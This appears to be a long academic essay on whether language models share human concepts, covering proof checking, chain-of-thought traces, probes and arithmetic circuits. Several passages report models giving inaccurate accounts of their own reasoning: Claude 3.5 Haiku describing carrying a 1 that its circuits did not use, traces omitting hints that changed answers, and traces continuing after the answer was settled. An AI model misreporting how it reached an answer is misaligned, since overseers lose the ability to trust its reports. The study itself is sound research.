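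The finished proof doesn't show what the model is sensitive to. It could be the concepts that mathematicians use, such as prime number or distance, a vast number of regularities about which lemmas tend to help with which goals, or a way of grouping problems that no mathematician would recognize.

Checking a proof also removes errors that would help us tell whether the model shares our concepts. If a model's notion of a prime number differed from ours in some unusual cases, it might write invalid steps in those cases, and the checker would reject them before anyone saw a finished proof. Problems the model failed to solve can also go unreported. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems its model had worked on without finding a solution, so we can't tell from the ten successes how often it fails.

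These results are even harder to interpret because people contributed to them. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and experts said that the unit distance proof would have been less convincing if mathematicians had not cleaned it up. When a mathematician explains her own proof, others can see which ideas she relied on and question her about them. But Alpöge published no ordinary paper, and Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported five days after the announcement that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers.

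## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

A finished proof in Lean reveals little about how a model found it. The trace a model writes before its answer looks more informative because it often contains plans, doubts and corrections. If the trace describes how the model reached the answer, it is good evidence of which concepts the model used. But a trace can help a model reach an answer, or make sense as an argument, without describing how the model reached it.

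A trace is useful if the model answers better with it than without it. It is valid if its steps derive the answer from the problem. It is an accurate record if it describes the computation that produced the answer. The rows of dots that helped some models were useful but not valid, because they derived nothing. If a pupil forgets to carry the 1 in 147 + 255 and writes down exactly what she did, her steps are an accurate record but are not valid.

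A useful trace shows that writing more helps the model, perhaps regardless of what it writes. Valid traces on many new problems show that a model can draw the inferences that belong to a concept, which is much of what Brandom requires. Boghossian also requires that those inferences help cause the conclusion. A valid trace is evidence of this only if it is also accurate.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers check a model's steps as well as its answers, because a correct answer can come from a shortcut. Steps written in ordinary English are difficult to check, so Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial word problems whose solution steps a program can check.

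### Organs in a salt marsh

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the small intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs each salt marsh has.

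All the arithmetic wraps around at 23, like hours on a clock, so no number is larger than 22. A correct trace contains these steps:

ilea per manatee = 18

manatees per marsh = 3 + 18 = 21

salivary glands per manatee = 21

organs per manatee = 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16

organs per marsh = 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

To get 14, a model has to ignore the walruses and work out the number of organs per manatee, which no sentence states.

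The checking program makes sure that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check. Adding the number of manatees to the number of ilea, instead of the number of salivary glands, would fail the check on quantities, even though both numbers are 21.

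That check is stricter than logic requires, because the problem states that the two numbers are equal and someone could correctly substitute one for the other. The program is also too lenient, because it doesn't check how a step combines its quantities. A trace that multiplies the wrong pairs can therefore pass and still end in a wrong answer.

### Right answers after wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights on problems of up to fifteen operations, each with a valid trace that contained no unnecessary steps. They tested it on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths. At fifteen operations, it answered 98.8 percent of the problems correctly, and 0.5 percent of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5 percent at twenty operations and 31.6 percent at twenty-three.

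About half of those invalid traces at twenty-three operations had consistent symbols and correct arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing each step with the problem. Most of the others didn't parse, for example because they used an undefined letter.

A wrong step can lead to a right answer by luck. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of a cheetah's mitral valves by the number of cells in the wrong organ, but the cheetah had no mitral valves, so the product was zero either way. Zeros are common in these problems, and always answering zero would score about 15 percent. In ordinary arithmetic, wrong steps would probably lead to more wrong answers. On problems with twenty-three operations, 234 of the 750 invalid traces reached the right answer because a wrong quantity or result happened to have the right value. Some of those substitutions may have been legitimate,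 but even if all of them were, 22 percent of the correct answers would still have invalid traces.

A valid trace still predicted a correct answer. At twenty-three operations, the model was right 94 percent of the time when its trace was valid and 32 percent of the time when it wasn't. The rates may also depend on the training. Ye and colleagues reported that their model solved 76.8 percent of such problems with every step valid, compared with 39.7 percent for this model. Anyone who had checked the traces only on problems of familiar length would have wrongly concluded that a correct answer practically guaranteed a valid trace.

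### Traces from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces from other problems. When one of these models had to find the number of bones in a shark, it wrote about canned peas and chicken wings and then gave the correct answer, 11. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82 percent of problems within the training range.

In another experiment, they replaced the opening sentences of each training trace with a jumble of the same tokens in random order. The models learned to write a jumble and then continue normally. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of training:

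| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10 percent of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30 percent of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The traces about canned peas didn't help the model that scored 82 percent, since the model that wrote no trace did better. The score therefore doesn't show that the content of a trace is irrelevant. The model without traces must have computed its answers inside the network, which was possible because most of the familiar problems were short. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only a fifth of those with fifteen.

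On long problems, the content of the traces mattered a great deal. At twenty-three operations, the model trained on valid traces got 58 percent right, while the one trained on traces from other problems got 17 percent, barely more than it would have got by always answering zero. This result is as important as the 82 percent, and it fits the argument that a long chain of dependent operations has to pass through the text.

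With 10 percent of the sentences shuffled, no trace passed the check, but accuracy was as good as with valid traces. Most of the trace was intact, and the shuffled sentences still contained names and numbers. In one trace from the model trained with 30 percent shuffled, later steps correctly used the numbers 13 and 22 from the shuffled sentences. In another, the model used 5 from the shuffled sentences where it needed 19, and the mistake led to a wrong answer. These models were probably still using the content of their traces, so a trace can be useful even when it isn't readable.

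### Did the model plan its solution?

Ye and colleagues drew a more favorable conclusion from the same kind of problem. Their models solved problems longer than any in training. Problems with fifteen operations alone had at least 7 billion possible solution patterns, far too many for a small model to memorize. The models also wrote almost no unnecessary steps, which Ye and colleagues argued requires a model to work out which quantities it needs before it starts writing.

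Evidence for this came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Before the model had written its first step, a probe could identify the necessary quantities with 99.8 percent accuracy on problems with fifteen operations and 94.7 percent on those with twenty-three.

Puduppully and colleagues offer another explanation for the short solutions. The training traces had no unnecessary steps, so the model may have learned from them to leave such steps out. When they trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40.2 percent of its traces on fifteen-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 percent for the model trained on the original traces. Every training question was also about the last quantity in its chain, the one that nothing else depended on. A model could therefore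 leave out the walruses by calculating toward that quantity, regardless of the question.

To test this, they kept the text of a problem and changed the question, as Ye and colleagues had done. For example, the question about the salt marsh could become how many salivary glands each manatee has. The answer is still 21, but the model no longer needs to calculate any totals of organs. In problems with twenty operations, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps from 0.4 to 3.7 percent. In problems with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. Between 89 and 97 percent of the unnecessary quantities were part of the calculation for the original question, although such quantities made up 18 to 28 percent of the unnecessary quantities the model could have added.

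The model therefore tends to calculate what the usual question would require. But if it always did this, nearly all of these traces would have contained unnecessary steps, and more than 90 percent had none. Ye and colleagues also found extra steps when they changed the question, and described them as planning errors. In more than half of these cases, their probe had labeled the extra quantity as necessary before the model wrote anything. A plan biased toward the usual question would explain both sets of results. Short traces alone are no longer good evidence of planning, but the probe experiments, which Puduppully and colleagues did not repeat, are still some evidence for it.

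### The log of a different maze

Training on irrelevant traces had a more surprising effect in an earlier maze study by some of the same researchers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million weights to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a log of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze. The models learned to write such a log before giving a path, and a program could replay the log to check that every move was legal.

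A model trained on correct logs solved 79.9 percent of mazes like those in its training, and 97.7 percent of those solutions came with a valid log. In a separate test with searches longer than any in training, 51.8 percent of the correct solutions had a valid log. A model trained on irrelevant logs, taken from other mazes, solved 83.3 percent of the first kind of maze, while one trained without logs solved 10 percent. On a second kind, with loops and open spaces, training with irrelevant logs raised the share solved to 89.1 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for correct logs.

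Irrelevant traces helped a lot with mazes but were slightly worse than no traces for word problems. Writing a long trace may give the network time to work on the maze internally, whatever the trace is about. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer word problems are different because they require more operations in sequence. A trace of the wrong maze has no obvious way to store the intermediate results of such a sequence. In the maze experiments, accuracy also fell when only some of the training traces were irrelevant and rose again when nearly all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning, which may be true of mazes but not of long word problems.

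The models then went through a further stage of training that rewarded correct paths and ignored the logs. For the model trained on the second type of maze with correct logs, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct solutions with valid logs fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. In a model trained on the first type, that share hardly changed. Rewarding only the answers can therefore make valid logs less common, but it doesn't always.

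### Should anyone call it thinking?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University took part in both the maze and the word-problem studies. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual names for traces mislead people. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" when its R1 model wrote "aha" partway through a solution. A person who says "aha" has suddenly understood something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no such internal state and that all that changes on its next pass is one more token in the text.

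Kambhampati and colleagues also think the names are dangerous. In an experiment by the same group, people who saw a model's trace along with its answer were more likely to accept wrong answers. They recommend that people check the answer itself and stop treating a plausible trace as a reason to trust it.

They don't claim that traces never make sense to a reader, but they think this may be an accident of training on human text. They suggest viewing a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, it writes some text A such that

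P(correct answer, given T and A) > P(correct answer, given T alone)

This inequality defines usefulness, and both a valid derivation and a meaningless string can satisfy it, so it doesn't show whether a particular trace helps because of what it means. On long word problems, relevant traces raised accuracy and traces about canned peas did not. The advice not to trust an answer just because its trace reads well is well supported, but the recommendation to stop looking for meaning in traces goes further than these experiments justify.

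### When the written steps go wrong

A model can look less capable than it is when its written steps are invalid. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave two open models 1,319 school mathematics problems. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, got 84.6 percent right when it wrote out its steps and 8.7 percent when told to give only the answer.

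The researchers then copied the internal state at a single token of the written solution into the network as it was about to answer the same problem without steps. For 99.5 percent of the problems, copying the state from at least one token led to the correct answer, including 205 of the 211 problems that Llama had got wrong when writing out its steps. In one of these, Imma feeds her three cats twice a day with 60 grams of food, and the question is how many days 720 grams will last. The written solution left out the number of cats and gave six days. After a state was copied from it, the model divided 720 by 360 and got two.

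The paper's title suggests that the network already contained the solution, but the evidence for this is weaker than 99.5 percent sounds. The researchers tried every token of the trace at about half the layers, and a single success was enough. If each transplant had only a 1 percent chance of working, and the chances were independent, five hundred attempts would produce at least one success with probability

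1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

When the researchers repeated the successful transplants with a random state of the same size in place of the copied one, 20.7 percent still led to the right answer. The other successes depended on the content of the copied state, but that content may not have been a solution. Llama wrote out new steps after many of the transplants. It was right in 62.5 percent of the cases where it wrote a full solution, compared with 10.8 percent of those where it gave only a number. States from early in the trace worked best, although little of the calculation had happened by then. The transplant may often have just prompted the model to work through the problem again.

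On either explanation, Llama could solve most of the problems it had got wrong in writing, so one bad trace is poor evidence that a model lacks the concepts a problem requires.

### What a trace leaves out

None of the experiments on word problems or mazes directly measured whether a valid trace accurately recorded how the model reached its answer. One way to test this is to edit a step and let the model continue. In the manatee problem, someone could change the number of salivary glands from 21 to 20. If the model uses that line as a number of glands, it should get 20 + 18 = 38, which becomes 15 organs per manatee. It should then get 21 × 15 = 315, which becomes 16 organs per marsh. If it still answers 14, it didn't rely on the line. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues made edits of this kind to traces from Claude models and found that the effect on the answers varied widely between tasks.

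Even if every step in a trace affects the answer, something missing from the trace may affect it too. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve open models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints about the answer. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend partly on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same traces, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

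An omission of this kind shows only that the trace is incomplete; the model may still have reasoned. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that people's explanations after the fact may also reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. Likewise, a model may describe carrying a 1 when its network found the sum another way, and its description then shows only that it can explain the column method.

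### From small models to large ones

Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to the strongest models. Their models were tiny by current standards and were trained on only one kind of problem, whereas a large model is trained on trillions of words and may have many ways of checking its work. The figure of 31.6 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current model's traces are invalid. But size alone doesn't ensure that a right answer follows valid steps. In the test by Barman and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, which has about 250 times as many weights as the small models, often gave the right total after misapplying the column rule.

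Large models show a parallel to the difference between short and long problems. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity while they were still writing. On easy questions that mostly required recalling a fact, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the trace could, and the model kept writing as if the question were still open. On difficult science questions that required several steps, they found what they call genuine reasoning. Stopping the model once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence cut the text by up to 80 percent on the easier questions and up to 30 percent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

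They also found that the model backtracked or wrote something like "aha" almost only in responses where the probes had detected a large change in the answer it favored. This is evidence against Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that no internal change corresponds to the word. But a model could write "aha" in the right kind of response and still give the wrong reason for changing its answer.

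## What does a model compute internally when it gets sums right?

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That method works, but the activity they traced inside the network followed a different one.

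### Reading a network's state and changing it

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Ye and colleagues used to look for planning, can show what information a network's activity contains. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet," a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is," although the nearest noun is singular. If a probe can tell from a layer's activity whether the subject of a new sentence is singular or plural, that layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and observe the output. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing this information made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects, so the model had been using it.

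In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used causal interventions to study how models do arithmetic. They gave a model "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose, the component mattered to the answer. They repeated this for each component to find the circuit, the part of the network causally responsible for arithmetic. When they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with average activity, the circuit still accounted for 96 percent of Llama 3 8B's performance.

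Such an intervention shows where a calculation happens but not what the calculation is. Causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm and tests whether the network's states match the algorithm's variables. If a model answers "What month is six months after October?" by combining a starting month with a number of months, some part of its state should hold the starting month. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by copying the part of the state that seemed to hold "October" into the network while it processed a question about two months after April. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October.

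The replacement follows a formula:

new state = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

Here h₁ is the state for the question about April, h₂ is the state for the question about October, and R picks out a few of the thousands of directions in which a state can vary. For months, eight directions were enough. The formula swaps the values along those directions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Just before one step in layer 18, such swaps produced the predicted answer more than 95 percent of the time, both for the starting month and for the number of months. Just after that step, the rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, so the model seems to combine the starting month and the number of months in that step.

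A training procedure searches for the directions, and the search is flexible enough that it might find some the model never normally uses. A good fit is stronger evidence if researchers run the same search for other algorithms and those fit worse.

### A bag of rules or a set of dials?

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in four models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. One neuron responded to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each of these heuristics leaves many answers open, but for 226 − 68 they together make 158 the most likely answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers, and 91 percent of them fitted a pattern the researchers had defined. Turning off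 all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it should affect from 95 percent to an average of 66 percent.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The errors fit this conclusion. Problems the model got wrong unexpectedly had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The model had rules for these problems, but they were too weak or too patchy.

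Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a tidier method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right. Inside the models, the numbers lay along a helix, like steps on a spiral staircase. The position of a number a combines its distance along a line with its angle on several circles. On a circle that takes T steps to go around, the position is

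(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)).

The main circles had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles, as on a clock face. For 36 + 59, the angles work out like this:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
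| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The straight-line part of the helix distinguishes 95 from 195. The smaller circles help separate neighboring numbers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100. A little noise there could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but on the circle of 2 both are half a turn away from 95. A line alone would be even worse than the circle of 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a very accurate line to GPT-J's numbers and used it to add, the line got less than 20 percent of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 percent.

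To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its real internal state for a number with the state the helix formula predicts. This worked nearly as well as restoring the whole original state. In GPT-J, one group of layers brings the two numbers together, the next computes the total's position on the helix, and the last turns that position into an answer. The researchers could not isolate how the network combines the angles. The helix was also a weaker fit for Llama-3.1-8B, which may use other methods as well.

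The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even totals follows a heuristic, but it can also be part of a computation on a circle with period 2. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups by period, and the neurons in each group together indicate the correct angle. Turning off these 28, about 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons, cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent, while turning off all the others in the layer left it at 86 percent. When only the two neurons that track odd and even were turned off, the model gave more probability to neighboring wrong answers. This looks more organized than a bag of heuristics, though it doesn't account for the neurons that respond to a range such as 150 to 180.

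### How Claude got 95

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the approach behind Anthropic's work on Claude. It first identifies features, which are interpretable building blocks of the model's computations, and then traces the circuits that connect them. For 36 + 59, the circuit had two paths:

1. Along one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a total near 92.
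2. Along the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a total ending in 5.
3. Both paths raised the probability of 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The second path works like a memorized table of one-digit sums, which many people also use. The first path's estimate only has to be less than 5 off, because the method picks the nearest number that ends in 5. An estimate of 92 gives 95, which is three away, rather than 85, which is seven away. An estimate of 88 would give the wrong answer, 85.

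Any method that combines a rough size with an exact last digit should tend to make errors of exactly 10, and GPT-J does. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the step that turns the position on the helix into an answer, where numbers 10 above and 10 below the total also get a high probability. A teacher who saw 85 for 36 + 59 would suspect a forgotten carry, as with the pupils whose faulty procedures Brown and Burton diagnosed. If GPT-J were failing to carry, its answers should be 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of that kind. Different procedures can therefore produce the same mistake, so a list of wrong answers may suggest the wrong procedure.

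The Anthropic researchers also found that Claude's last-digit features were active when nobody had asked for a sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In a line of code that multiplied the sum of 4 and 5 by 3, Claude used the 9 as an intermediate result and answered 27. On an inferential role theory, this matters more than whether the method looks familiar, because it shows that one internal result can lead to different conclusions in different settings.

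### August as the number eight

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by computing the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers turn into February. The model also arranges the months in a circle, but they found no such circle at the place where it combines the two inputs. By contrast, the small network that learned to add around a circle of 113 numbers worked roughly by moving around that circle.

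The evidence comes from copying the model's internal state from one task into another. When the researchers copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February rather than 14. When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to write 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. States from questions whose answer was March led to 3 or 15, depending on what the month numbers added up to. The model used the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

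The word "August" contains no digit, so the model can't be adding just by matching digits in its input. How it represents numbers still depends on how people write them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared models trained to add six-digit numbers in different notations. Probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in a model trained on base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in a model trained on base 15. People's methods depend on notation too, since we carry at ten only because we write numbers in base ten.

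All of these findings about language models involve small numbers, most of which the model reads as a single token, and the model answers without writing any steps. They don't explain how a model carries from one chunk of a thirty-digit number to the next, which we would need to know to explain Lucie-7B's collapse.

### Longer number, longer unit

One can decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m by converting both lengths to the same unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on such comparisons. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close.

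The researchers then tried to predict which answer a model would favor, and how strongly, from various cues. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths that were close, the true difference in length explained 2 percent of the variation in its preferences. Two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 percent. If the model compares 1.2 m with either 110 cm or 130 cm, the length in centimeters has the larger number and 1.2 m has the larger unit. But 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm and shorter than 130 cm, so a model that relied only on these two cues would get one of the comparisons wrong.

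Sasaki and colleagues also used causal abstraction to compare several algorithms. The best match was one that finds the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and then combines them. It beat an algorithm that first puts both quantities on a common scale. This supports a particular order of steps, but it is weaker evidence that the models use heuristics. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units, the first quantity is larger exactly when

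(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) > 0.

A model that calculated both differences exactly and added them would always be right without converting anything. The evidence that the models use heuristics instead is that the crude cues predict their preferences much better than the exact differences do.

### Circuits that ignore the content

Shea distinguishes computations tied to particular contents from computations that work for any content. This distinction is easier to test on tasks where the content can be anything. Suppose a program contains the lines x = 7, y = x and z = y, and the task is to find z. Millière and Buckner describe how Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on symbolic programs like this. Early in training, the network relied on shallow rules tied to particular content. Later it developed a mechanism that follows the chain of assignments, with specialized components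 moving information from one position in the text to another. Interventions showed that the mechanism responds to the program's structure regardless of which variables or values it contains.

That network learned only one formal task, but Feng and Steinhardt found a similar mechanism in language models trained on ordinary text. These models mark which things belong together by adding a shared tag to their internal states. After reading that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, such a model would have one tag for Ann and Paris and another for Bob and Rome. The tags carry no information about people or cities.

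Kim and colleagues (2025) found a general circuit for syllogisms that a model's knowledge of the world can override. For example, "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. A model might reject it because the general circuit failed, or because the circuit worked but what the model had learned about penguins outweighed it. Weakening the influence of that stored knowledge could distinguish the two explanations. If the model then accepted the argument as valid, it already had the rule.

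By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that a general method replaces heuristics for sums. As Pythia-6.9B trained, the heuristics built up gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. Training strongly favored a general rule in Wu's network, because following chains of variables was all it had to learn. A language model has to predict every kind of text, and heuristics that work for common sums may be good enough for that.

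### Does a strange method count against the concept?

An accountant might work out 36 + 59 in her head as 36 + 60 − 1, use the column method on paper, and check a long bill by rounding. We would still say she has one concept of addition. If a concept is defined by its inferential role, many mechanisms can realize it, so Claude's use of two paths to add is not evidence that it lacks the concept. A failure to connect the total with subtraction, counting or the room needed for the sheep would be evidence against its having the concept.

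Beckmann and Queloz accept that models have a kind of understanding but think such "parallel mechanisms" make it radically different from ours. One difference is that the accountant knows her shortcut works because 59 is one less than 60. Claude could surely write that explanation too, but given its remark about carrying the 1, the explanation would be poor evidence that knowing why the shortcut works played any part in its answer.

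On Boghossian's account, the carried 1 was not Claude's reason for answering 95, because it didn't help cause the answer. The near-92 feature and the ends-in-5 feature did help cause it, and together they support 95, but the circuit doesn't show whether the model takes them to support it. Brandom's account is less strict. It allows someone to find a result by a hunch and justify it afterwards, as long as the justification is good and the speaker stands by it.

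Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard would exclude the arithmetic circuits, because a neuron that responds to totals between 150 and 180 does not apply a rule of logic to sentence-like thoughts. It would also exclude a person who just sees that 36 + 59 must be about 95. Wu's mechanism comes closer to meeting the standard, but it is still an open question whether its states are sentence-like, and Millière and Buckner leave open whether its rule is robust enough.

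A model's internal states can represent something definite even when no single neat algorithm produces them. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activity, and when they changed its internal record of one square, the model's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. Later work found that the model updates this record using many local and sometimes conflicting rules.

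Finding a helix doesn't by itself show that a model represents numbers. The philosopher Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that matching structures are easy to find. The slight differences in color among someone's neurons might happen to match the layout of their town, but nothing in the brain responds to those colors. For a match to count as representation, the system has to be sensitive to the internal structure, and its success has to depend on how well that structure fits the thing it stands for. The interventions on the helix are good evidence that the model is sensitive to the helix's structure. Another of Kantamneni and Tegmark's results at least suggests that the model's success depends on the fit. When they fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, the states it predicted did not help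 the model get sums right.

### Finding the error inside

A wrong answer can be more informative than a correct one if researchers can see what the model represented internally when it answered. Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers use a probe to check whether the model's internal state represents the subject as plural. If it does, they change that representation to singular and leave everything else the same. If the model now writes a singular verb, this is evidence that the error came from misrepresenting the subject as plural.

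The same steps would work for a model that answers 392 to 147 + 255. A probe trained on other sums could show whether the state holds 392 or 402. If it holds 392, researchers could change it to 402 and see what the model writes. They would also have to check that the change corrected the total and didn't just make the model more likely to write "402." One way is to ask for twice the total, which should give 804 if the total was corrected. Feucht and colleagues' swaps pass a similar check, since inserting a state taken from 6 + 8 into questions about months led the model to answer February.

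Feucht and colleagues also examined questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong. It often fails on questions such as which month is twenty months after October, where it has to turn 30 into June. When the researchers copied internal states from these failed questions into ordinary sums, the model wrote the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases it had added correctly and then failed to find the month, so a wrong month doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't add.

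Researchers need a standard of correctness before they can run the test, because changing a model's state shows that the model uses it but not which value it should have held. Suppose a model computes Kripke's quus and so answers 5 to 68 + 57. Its state would hold 5, and if researchers changed this to 125, the model would write 125. A model that adds but had made a strange mistake would respond in the same way.

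Williams bases the standard for judging a model's answer on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone knew. A model that answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to give the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. On this view, the feedback used to train the model determines its task. If a model was rewarded for correct answers, its sums should be judged by the rules of addition. GPT-J was trained only to predict text, but most text gives 95 for 36 + 59, so 85 is an error by either standard. The two standards would differ for a sum that most people get wrong.

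| What researchers find after a wrong total | Which reading it favors |
|---|---|
| The state holds the correct total | Shared concept, with a slip after the adding |
| The state holds a wrong total, and correcting it also corrects what follows from it | Some concept of a total, and the shared one if training made addition the standard |
| On new sums too, the state holds the totals that a stated rival rule gives | A different method, or a different concept if the model also defends those totals |
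| No state holds a total, and changing the best candidates has no orderly effect | No concept, unless the researchers looked in the wrong place |

The last result would be the hardest to establish, because a probe can miss a total that the network stores in an unfamiliar form. For example, early researchers might have missed the helix if they had looked only for digits.

Even a state that holds 402 and affects the answer needn't be a belief that the total is 402. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like state:

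- Accuracy: the state should generally track the truth.
- Coherence: it should be consistent with the model's other such states.
- Uniformity: one method of reading it should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Popular probes for truth have done badly by this standard. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognize true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A probe that responded to familiar wording and was unaffected by the "not" would fail this way.

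The sums inside Llama-3.1-8B do better on two of the conditions. The same directions work for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which is a limited kind of uniformity, and the swaps show that the model uses them. The sums are often accurate even when the final answer is wrong. Coherence is harder to judge because Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backward. A model that represents six months after August as 14 should also represent six months before the following February as 8.
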